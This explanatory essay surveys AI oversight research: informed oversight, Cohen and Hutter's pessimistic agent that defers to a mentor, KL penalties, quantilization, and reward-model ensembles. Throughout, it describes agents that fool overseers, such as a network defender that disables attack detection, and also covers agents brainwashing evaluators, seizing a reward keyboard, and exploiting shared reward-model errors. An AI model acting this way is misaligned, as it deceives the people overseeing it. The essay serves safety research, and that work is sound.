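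Christiano's original example was an AI meant to produce original art. An overseer looking at a finished picture may be unable to tell whether the AI plagiarised it. If the AI looked up other pictures while it worked, the overseer can check which ones. If the AI memorised them during training, the overseer would need some way to extract that information from the model. Dai did not see why original art mattered, so Christiano turned to an AI that defends a computer network. An overseer can watch every bit the AI sends and still learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence may do enormous damage.

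A more intelligent overseer does not necessarily solve this. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives an example with a function O that we can assume is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. Suppose a string of binary digits is valuable only if it equals O(111x) for some x. The agent can pick an x and compute the string, but an overseer who sees only the string cannot tell whether such an x exists, even if the overseer is smarter than the agent, because an x of 100 binary digits has about 10³⁰ possible values. A strict pessimist would give every string the same low score, so the agent would have no reason to produce a valuable one. If the agent reveals x, the overseer can check the string with a single calculation.

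Arbital then reverses the example, so that a string is valuable only if it does *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. The agent is supposed to pick a string at random. A string it secretly computed from an x would look just as random, and an honest agent has no x to reveal. The overseer would have to see how the agent arrived at the string, which requires some understanding of how the agent thinks.

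Dai guessed that the overseer's real handicap was its lack of memory. The agent has learned from all its training data, while the overseer starts afresh with each action. He proposed giving the overseer the data too. Christiano thought this was a reason to believe that informed oversight might be possible, but not a solution, because the agent's training has found complicated regularities that an overseer reading the same data may not find.

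### When "it worked before" counts as understanding

Dai asked why the overseer can't notice that X reliably turns out well and approve of X on that basis. Christiano replied that an overseer who accepts success as sufficient evidence faces the original problem again, because the agent may know why an apparent success was not a real one.

Christiano illustrated the danger with the network defender. The overseer wants protection from attacks and gives a high reward when no attack appears to have occurred. The agent searches for actions that lead the overseer to that conclusion, and finds one that disables attack detection. Dai objected that this overseer was scoring in hindsight, whereas he had been talking about one who scores only on foresight. Christiano conceded that he had been switching between proposals, but pointed out that the risk does not depend on hindsight. Overseers often predict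 that an action will do well because similar actions did well in the past. Using this reasoning can make a foresight-based reward encourage the same tampering, but leaving it out makes overseers less competitive.

A long record of success may not help the overseer tell protection from tampering. Suppose a new security measure has a 0.9% chance of stopping attacks and a 0.1% chance of disabling the detector. Otherwise it does nothing, and the detector stays silent on 90% of days. If the measure did nothing, the probability of 200 silent days in a row would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, so after such a run the overseer can practically rule out that possibility. But the detector would be silent every day whether the measure had stopped the attacks or disabled the detector. The probability that the measure works has therefore risen from 0.9% to 90%, and the probability that it disabled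 the detector has risen from 0.1% to 10%. Another thousand silent days would not change either probability. The overseer needs different evidence, such as an inspection of the detector, to separate the two explanations.

MONA is vulnerable to this problem when its overseers learn from experience. Even if an overseer scores each action before seeing its results, misleading results from earlier projects may have shaped its opinion of such actions.

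### Judging the agent's idea as if it were your own

Dai then proposed that the overseer ask itself how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of it itself. The overseer would sometimes approve of actions whose bad consequences it had not foreseen, but people who make their own decisions do that too.

Christiano thought the two cases were different, because someone who makes a sophisticated decision has usually reached it by understanding why it should work. He allowed that people may instead find an action by luck or through a very powerful search, but he considered powerful searches frightening for the same reason as powerful agents.

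The amount of search can matter more than the standard of judgement. Suppose that one security measure in 10,000 fools the detector, and that any such measure earns a perfect score, which no other measure quite reaches. A person who thinks of 20 measures and picks the best-looking one has about a 0.2% chance of picking one that fools the detector. A training run that tries a million measures will find about a hundred of them, and will settle on one if it reliably favours the highest score, even though the overseer applies the same test in both cases. An overseer who asks "what if this were my idea?" gives the agent's proposal a level of trust that is reasonable only for ideas from a small and well-understood search.

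Dai replied that a person with an imperfect detector, who tries various measures and repeats whatever seems to work, could also end up relying on a measure that fools the detector. He is right that people run this risk without any AI, and the 0.2% is an example of it. But this does not show that the risk stays small when an agent does the searching.

The strict rule has a similar weakness. Another participant in the thread imagined an agent that searches for a plan that serves a malicious purpose, looks good to the overseer and has a normal explanation. The rule would not penalise such a plan, because the plan isn't confusing. Dai answered that continued training should favour a slightly different agent that cares more about looking good and less about the malicious purpose, until the malicious purpose disappears. The other participant replied that this might be true in theory, but that reinforcement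 learning does not reliably find the best possible agent.

Dai had a different worry about very capable agents. Training an agent hard enough to look good to the overseer will produce actions that exploit flaws in the overseer's judgement, such as bugs in its code or errors in unfamiliar situations, even if nobody intends this. If the agent does not know that its action exploits a flaw, an overseer who knew everything the agent knows would miss it too. Informed oversight would therefore prevent bad approvals caused by the agent's private knowledge, but other safeguards would have to prevent accidental exploitation.

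### Byrnes's attempt to save the idea without amplification

Much of the thread assumes that amplification can eventually produce an overseer good enough for the job. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doesn't expect amplification to work very well. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to keep approval-directed agents without amplification. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme.

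Byrnes starts from a point made by Abram Demski, another researcher. An agent that tries to get a good evaluation from a human in the future may deceive or brainwash that human. An agent that submits its plans to the human's *present* judgement has less reason to, because the human would dislike a plan to brainwash them. But a person cannot vet every plan an AI considers. Even a human considers millions of plans a year in ordinary life, and useful AI work might require billions or trillions of evaluations. Developers would therefore need a learned substitute for the human's judgement inside the AI.

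This increases the loss of capability. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that wonders whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The simulated overseer doesn't know what the phrase means, so it has no basis for approving even the thought of looking into it. Suppose that a discovery takes 20 steps, and that the overseer recognises the value of any good step 90% of the time. If it judges only the finished proposal, with the same reliability, it approves 90% of the time, but if it has to approve every step and its errors are independent, the AI completes the sequence only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. One commenter replied that an unfamiliar concept is either nonsense or something the AI built out of other concepts, which an overseer might be able to follow. The AI would then again be responsible for explaining itself.

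Byrnes looks to human pride for a possible solution. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, so Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex might later win Hugh's praise by pretending to be honest, but when he considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled, which deters him. In the comments, Byrnes adds that the admired person may be long dead or fictional and need not know anything about the admirer's work, so a string theorist can try to live up to the standards of someone who could never have judged string theory.

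This suggests a narrower form of default pessimism, although Byrnes does not put it in those terms. The overseer would judge the agent's conduct, such as whether a plan involves misleading anyone, and would not lower the score merely because it could not follow the physics. An honest proposal for an accelerator the overseer does not understand could then be tested in some other way to see whether it works. The overseer would still have to recognise dishonesty in a plan made of concepts it does not share, and Byrnes describes the AI's plans as part of an inscrutable model of the world. A commenter also objected that imagined approval may drift away from what is good, with nothing to correct it. Byrnes says he does not know whether the human example leads to a solution.

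## An agent that expects the worst and can ask a mentor

Dai and Christiano left open what it means to understand an action, and what an agent should do once its overseer has marked down everything unfamiliar. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives exact answers for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible. When the mentor, a trusted demonstrator, seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. This combines default pessimism with abstention, although the doubts are the agent's rather than its overseer's.

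### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world models, each a hypothesis about its surroundings that predicts the next observation and reward after any history of actions. Each model ν has a weight w(ν), the agent's probability that ν is true. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight from models that predict badly to models that predict well.

A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each step the agent sorts the models from most to least probable and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. If Mᵝ is the resulting set, the agent follows the policy

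πᵝ = argmax_π min_{ν in Mᵝ} V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected total reward from following policy π if model ν is true, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each policy, the agent finds the model in the set that gives the lowest V. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The agent also keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to hand over control, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. Let Y be the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy, and Z a positive random number drawn anew for each decision. The agent hands over control if X > Y + Z or if Y = 0. It therefore asks more often when the mentor seems more likely to do much better.

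### An example with three world models

Suppose the agent cares only about its next reward and has to choose between a routine and an unfamiliar shortcut.

| World model | Weight | Reward for the routine | Reward for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0, now and forever after |

With β = 0.6, the set includes only A, and the agent takes the shortcut. With β = 0.9, it includes A and B, and the shortcut's worst case is 0.6, which still beats the routine. With β = 0.99, it also includes C, the worst case drops to 0, and the agent keeps to the routine. An overseer who subtracted one standard deviation from the mean would have scored the shortcut at 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 and approved it. Worst-case planning gives an improbable disaster much more influence than that subtraction does, but only when β is high enough for the set to include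 it.

Suppose that β = 0.99 and the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the mentor always follows the routine and a 20% chance that the mentor always takes the shortcut. Let Z be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent draws the shortcut-taking mentor and model A with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Then X is 0.9, and the agent asks if Z is below 0.4, which happens a fifth of the time. It draws the same mentor and model B with probability 0.05, and then asks one time in 20. No other draw leads to a request, so the agent asks with probability 0.14 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03, or about once in 33 steps.

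If the mentor takes the shortcut and the reward is 0.9, this rules out B and C, and the agent uses the shortcut from then on. If the mentor follows the routine, the weights of the world models stay the same, because all three predicted 0.5. But the agent now knows that this mentor never takes the shortcut, so it stops asking and never learns the shortcut's reward. Handing control to the mentor therefore gives a pessimistic agent the evidence it lacks about an action only if the mentor sometimes takes that action.

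### Why the agent catches up with the mentor

Let μ be the true world and πᵐ the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1,

lim inf (as t → ∞) [ V(πᵝ, μ) − V(πᵐ, μ) ] ≥ 0

The agent's own policy eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor's would, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. Both results hold for every β between 0 and 1.

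The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's world models and the mentor's true policy is among its mentor models. It also assumes that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive minimum, although the agent considers zero possible. In Filan's extreme version, the agent knows that rewards can range from zero to a billion and always receives at least 900 million, so it has a lot to lose by trying anything strange.

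To see why the agent catches up, suppose that the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The true world model and the true mentor model never lose all their weight, so the agent would keep drawing them together, detecting the mentor's advantage and asking for help. Each request would give it evidence of what happens under the mentor's policy. Eventually every model in the worst-case set would predict those results almost correctly, so the worst-case value of the mentor's policy would be close to its true value. The agent would then adopt that policy or a better one, and the margin would disappear. Without a margin, X rarely exceeds Y by more than Z, so the requests die out.

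The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that no useful limit is possible in such general environments because some contain traps, which are mistakes no agent can recover from. The theorem also compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that had wrecked a laboratory would still satisfy the inequality if the mentor could do no better from that point, so proving safety requires a separate result.

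### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety result concerns events. An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, such as all histories in which the latest action sends an email to the White House. E is unprecedented if it has not yet happened in the agent's history, whether the agent or the mentor was acting. Nobody has to define E in advance or notice when it happens.

Let μ_E be a world model that matches the true world μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Cohen and Hutter prove that

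P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the weight of this model at the start. Bringing β close enough to 1 makes the chance of failure as small as the designers want.

The proof relies on μ and μ_E making identical predictions until E happens. Until then, no evidence can separate them, so the ratio of their weights stays constant and the agent cannot dismiss μ_E without also dismissing the true model, μ. The true model rarely loses much weight. For example, the chance that its weight ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%. So μ_E probably keeps a weight above 1 − β. The other models' weights then add up to less than β, so the agent has to include μ_E in the worst-case set. Any policy that would now cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, calls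 the mentor.

In the three-model example, if A is true and E is taking the shortcut, then C is the model μ_E. Its weight is 0.05, so with β = 0.99 the theorem guarantees at least an 80% chance that the agent is never the first to take the shortcut. With β = 0.9995 the guarantee rises to 99%. The agent in the example is safer than the theorem guarantees, because its weights do not change while it follows the routine. The guarantee is weaker because it must also cover runs of misleading observations.

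The guarantee requires μ_E to be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. The guarantee does not cover events that take more computation than this to recognise.

Every action creates a new history, so an agent that avoided everything unprecedented could not act at all. Christiano made the same objection to Dai's rule. Cohen and Hutter's agent can still act because β is fixed and the guarantee is weaker for events with less weight. If μ_E starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. At β = 0.99, the theorem gives no guarantee about that event. The designers thus decide how much novelty to allow by choosing β. But an unprecedented event can be good, like the first cure for a disease, or bad, like the first explosion in the laboratory, and the weights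 measure how plausible the agent finds a sudden loss of reward, not how much harm the event would do.

Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally and without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism discourages reward hacking. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to test whether doing so brings more reward. If a pessimistic agent also considers it plausible that reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, its worst-case estimate of the reward from seizing the keyboard will be low.

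### When the mentor sets a bad precedent

If the mentor causes E even once, the protection against E disappears, because the agent sees a positive reward where μ_E predicted zero and so rules out μ_E. For example, if a mentor skips a safety check and nothing bad happens, the agent loses its reason never to skip that check.

As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would *never* take goes to zero. This result does not cover actions the mentor would take very rarely. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose Move 37 one time in ten thousand, so the result would not prevent the agent from adopting that move. It also would not prevent the agent from habitually making a blunder that a human makes just as rarely, if the blunder was well rewarded.

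On the other hand, the mentor does not have to judge anything. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human supervisor may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but we could still trust them not to carry it out. This is an advantage over foresight-based reward, which depends heavily on the overseer's ability to recognise bad actions.

### How far the agent can surpass the mentor

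The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

Cohen and Hutter have no theorem showing that the agent will surpass a mentor by much in a complicated world. Their informal argument is that a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit any pattern that it is more than 99% sure of, and that humans often miss such patterns. This assumes that performance does not drop sharply as pessimism increases, but in the three-model example, if A is true, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the agent's reward from 0.9 to 0.5. Cohen and Hutter also mention an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. When an agent learns from fixed data, strong pessimism can turn into plain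 imitation.

The agent also needs far too much computation to build, because it has to compare policies across an enormous number of world models. This is feasible only when the models are very simple. The theorems about it therefore describe what a practical system might approximate.

### Why staying close to a human imitator is weaker

Developers of language models already use a restraint that sounds similar. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the model for moving away from a base model, which has learned to predict human text. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average of log(agent's probability ÷ base model's probability) over the actions the agent takes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this restraint can fail when the base model is only an imitation of the people the developers trust. If those people never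 take some action but the base model gives it a 1% probability, an agent that copies the base model takes the action 1% of the time and incurs no penalty.

A reward-seeking agent can make this much worse. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some simple, unprecedented event, then predicts that they will maximise reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so a careful Bayesian imitator keeps some weight on the switch. If describing the switch takes 20 bits, the imitator gives it a weight of roughly one in a million. The agent then incurs a penalty of about ln(2²⁰) ≈ 14 for switching, and almost no further penalty for maximising reward afterwards. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

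This is nearly the same construction as μ_E, but Cohen and Hutter's agent plans to guard against the hypothesis it cannot rule out, while the agent with the KL penalty treats that hypothesis as permission to act.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on Mixtral played the teacher and earned reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. When the total KL divergence could not exceed 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The agent used much of the permitted divergence on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and still did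 in 84.7% when the limit was 10. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that its base model cannot rule out, but it does not test the claim that the behaviour with the highest reward tends to be simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives it. For example, if three plausible models give the shortcut probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the routine 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the imitator gives the shortcut 0 and the routine 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks for help. If the true model of the mentor is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor does. An agent that stays close to the imitator is then guaranteed to be at least as close to the mentor.

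The cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so requests become rare but may never stop. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Systems that learn when to ask are more practical, since Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to approximate their imitator. They also accept that it may hold back the most capable agents, and aim only for "decently-superhuman performance".

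### Quantilization

Quantilization, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), improves on trusted behaviour without planning for the worst case. A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the actions by expected reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that the distribution contains.

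If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, because the quantilizer keeps at least a fraction q of the distribution and scales it up. If c(a) ≥ 0 is a hidden harm that the reward does not measure, it follows that

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted behaviour, or 100 times for q = 0.01. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. If one human action in 10,000 does serious hidden harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose such an action at most 1% of the time, even if the harmful actions rank highest.

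But the same factor also limits useful new actions. Move 37 is just as rare in human play, so the same quantilizer would play it at most 1% of the time. It could play the move every time only if q were 0.0001, which would allow hidden harm to grow by a factor of 10,000.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs an upper limit on hidden benefits. People's actions may look harmless on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. The top fraction of those actions could include the harms without the benefits. If hidden benefits have no limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

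Quantilization can become much riskier on long tasks. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps with q = 0.5, the probability of a harmful sequence may rise by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Ranking whole plans keeps the factor at 2, but the trusted distribution must then contain good whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step problems and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially. This makes quantilization much closer to practical use than Cohen and Hutter's agent.

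Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and misleading rewards. In one task, the reward measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. The quantilizers beat an agent that maximised the misleading reward on all three tasks. Only a quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, one of which was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

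### How the methods compare with MONA

Filan suggested to Lindner that conservative agents perform worst, followed by MONA, then quantilization, with unrestricted optimisation performing best. He thought some setting of q would probably bring a quantilizer down to MONA's level, but said it is hard to know which settings are safe. Lindner agreed that MONA probably outperforms conservative agents, because those agents optimise the same reward less hard, while MONA's use of approval adds a separate source of foresight. He saw no clear winner between MONA and quantilization, since developers can adjust both to trade performance for safety, and he wanted an empirical comparison.

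Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less favourable to methods like Taylor's. It groups them as attempts to optimise less strongly and expects them to reduce performance too much, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. It expects myopic training to restrict only long-range planning. This assessment conflicts with Filan's ranking, but it is a forecast rather than a measurement, and it comes from the company that developed MONA.

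No ranking of the methods holds for every task, because they rely on different human abilities. MONA can learn an action that people would never think of but would recognise as good. A quantilizer will never take that action, because it has zero probability in the trusted distribution, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid it too. But if people occasionally take a good action by instinct and would score it badly when asked, a quantilizer can make it more common, while MONA trains the agent to avoid it.

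Lindner also suggested combining the methods, so that an agent optimises its reward cautiously and gets its foresight from approval. Filan's proposed Go experiment could compare the methods' performance, since one amateur-strength program could serve as the mentor, the trusted distribution and the source of approval. Comparing their safety would require a task with a flawed reward, such as the test-writing task.

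## Lowering the score when several reward models disagree

Cohen and Hutter's agent compares more hypotheses than any computer could handle. Developers of language models can approximate its caution by training four or five reward models and lowering an answer's score when they disagree about it. This is the most common form of default pessimism in practice.

### Turning disagreement into a lower score

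A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. To build a group of reward models, called an ensemble, developers repeat the training on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. The resulting models score typical answers similarly. But the comparisons barely constrain the scores of atypical answers, so the models can differ widely on those.

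Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, R_k of k models. One takes their mean, another their minimum, and the third subtracts a multiple of their variance:

R = mean(R₁, …, R_k) − λ × variance(R₁, …, R_k)

Suppose four models score two answers to the same question, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Four scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
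|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.8, 5.0, 5.0, 5.2 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.99 |
| Unfamiliar | 0, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 0 | −0.25 |

The unfamiliar answer has the higher mean score, but both pessimistic rules rank the familiar one higher. The variance is 0.02 for the familiar answer and 12.5 for the unfamiliar one, so penalising variance reverses the ranking once λ exceeds about 0.08. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

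Taking the minimum can fail when the models' scores have different baselines. Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted preference between them, so one model could score every answer to a question ten points higher than another model does and fit the data equally well. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

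With the variance penalty, the unfamiliar answer ends up below the lowest score that any model gave it. Hahami and colleagues trace this to an approximation that is exact only when the scores follow a bell curve. Their general formula is

R = −β log( average of e^(−Rᵢ/β) )

The formula describes an imaginary opponent who shifts weight towards the models with the lowest scores and incurs a penalty for doing so. As β grows, the penalty prevents this shift and R approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, R approaches the minimum. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, which gives the unfamiliar answer a score of 1.38. Removing both minus signs produces an optimistic rule that scores the same answer at 8.02, because it treats disagreement as a chance that the answer is very good. Hahami and colleagues derive both rules and recommend the pessimistic one for preventing reward hacking, though the four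 scores alone are not enough to choose between them.

They also point out that a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of how much its models disagree. If the scores follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from five models has a typical relative error of √(2/4), or about 71%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 200 models.

### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by measuring true quality with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models, of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and later scored the answers those models helped select. The researchers grouped the smaller models into ensembles of five. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that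 rate.

A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the answers. In one set of tests, the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each question. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' picks scored about 30% higher on the gold model than the average single model's picks when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as the number of answers grew if the ensemble picked by the plain mean, but not if it picked by the minimum or with the variance penalty.

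Overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Both pessimistic rules reduced it, but they prevented it only with a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Some of these gains come from averaging rather than pessimism. With the largest reward models and noisy labels, answers picked by the ensemble's mean score beat those picked by single models 72.3% of the time, and adding the variance penalty raised this only to 73.8%. In reinforcement learning the corresponding figures were 56.2% and 63.1%, so pessimism contributed more there. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can keep moving towards answers the models disagree on. In the runs with noisy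 labels and mid-sized reward models, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when Coste and colleagues trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when they added the variance penalty.

The experiment treats the gold model's scores as true quality, which limits what the results can show. In one published sample, the task was to name the airport closest to Seattle. Training on a single reward model produced a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. Training with the variance penalty produced a much tidier answer, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city. The airport is actually about 14 miles south. The penalty could discourage repetition that some of the reward models scored low, but it could not correct a factual error that none of them detected.

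### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with real human preference data. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed. They turned each version into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same initial language training run with ensembles whose members came from different runs.

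They measured quality with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, and checked the largest models' results with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences. The table shows how often the larger T5 model preferred the selected answer to one the language model produced without selection. All the reward models compared in the table have 3 billion parameters.

| How the answer was selected | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
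|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared initial training, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Separate initial training, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate initial training, mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Separate initial training, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Diversity helped more than pessimism. On assistant replies, using the minimum score instead of the mean lost about two thirds of the ensemble's advantage over a single model. With the smallest reward models, however, subtracting the standard deviation helped on summaries, raising the figure from 72.1% to 73.1%. Pessimism may be more useful when the individual models are weak.

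Ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown that diversity was needed. The 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them with separate initial training each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time.

Under heavier optimisation, the assistant's scores fell even with ensembles. Using the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 when training the assistant. The average score the larger T5 model gave the assistant fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with single reward models, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of a separately trained ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation from that mean made the fall steeper, from 1.70 to 0.64.

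Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that training had exaggerated. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists. After training on the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble did not prevent any of this, because all its members rewarded the same habits.

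A simple model of the errors explains why. Write each model's score as

Rᵢ = v + b + eᵢ

where v is the answer's true quality, b is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is model i's own error. Because b is the same in every score, it has no effect on the variance. Averaging shrinks the individual errors but leaves b untouched. The minimum of five bell-curve errors lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, so it can offset a shared error only up to that size. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 and b is 4, the minimum still overrates the answer by 2.84 on average.

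Suppose every 100 words add 1 point to an answer's true value up to 300 words, after which extra words add nothing. Four reward models have learned that every 100 words add 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points, but they haven't learned the limit. They score a 2,000-word answer at 18, 20, 20 and 22, when its true value is 3. The variance is 2, so a λ of 0.5 lowers the average score from 20 to 19. The models disagree a little more than usual, but the penalty removes only one point of the 17-point error.

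Search makes the problem worse because, under a penalty on disagreement, the agent gains less from exploiting an error that only one model makes, so shared errors become the best remaining way to get an undeserved score. Low disagreement at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that measure how far an answer lies from the training data, as Yu and colleagues' penalty for unusual answers is meant to do.

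### When the penalty hits a good answer

In the table of four models, the unfamiliar answer might deserve its 9, but taking the minimum gives it a 0 because one model scored it 0.

The harm such vetoes do depends on how common good answers are. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 unfamiliar answers, of which 100 are good. Each of five reward models accepts 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, and the models' errors are independent. A single model accepts 90 good answers and 270 bad ones. Requiring all five to accept an answer leaves about 59 good ones and 2 bad ones. That seems a good trade if the agent needs only a few good answers, but the 41 good answers it rejects could include a breakthrough. If the models always make the same errors, all five accept exactly what one would, so the extra models provide no protection.

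Reward models can also disagree because the people who labelled their training data disagreed. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates between human annotators of only 60% to 75%, and found that noisy labels made the variance within their ensembles much higher from the start of training. An answer that some people love and others dislike may therefore be penalised even when the models have learned well how people rate it. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) separates ambiguity in the human data from uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned. Reward models that predict a spread of ratings capture the ambiguity. To capture the second kind, Bayesian reward models keep a range of plausible network settings. An overseer who penalises both kinds will steer the agent towards answers that nobody objects to.

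Developers can also use disagreement between models to decide what to label next. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses it to help choose which reasoning steps to label, and finds that it complements a single model's own uncertainty. Labeling can then show that an unusual step is good, provided that someone can judge it.

### Newer reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

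Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one network three small output layers, each producing its own score. With a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this design reached about the same gold scores as three full models. However, the three output layers share almost all of the network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were less robust even when their members shared only the initial training.

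Another method that needs little compute keeps a single output layer but tracks which features of an answer the training comparisons have tested. Suppose 99 comparisons varied feature A by one unit and none varied feature B. With a standard setting for the method's initial uncertainty, an answer with one unit of A gets an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1, while an answer with one unit of B gets 1. Ten units of A also give an uncertainty of 1, so the penalty grows as an answer moves further from what the comparisons covered, even if all the members of an ensemble would agree about it. The method still works only if the network represents the new answer differently from the answers in those comparisons.

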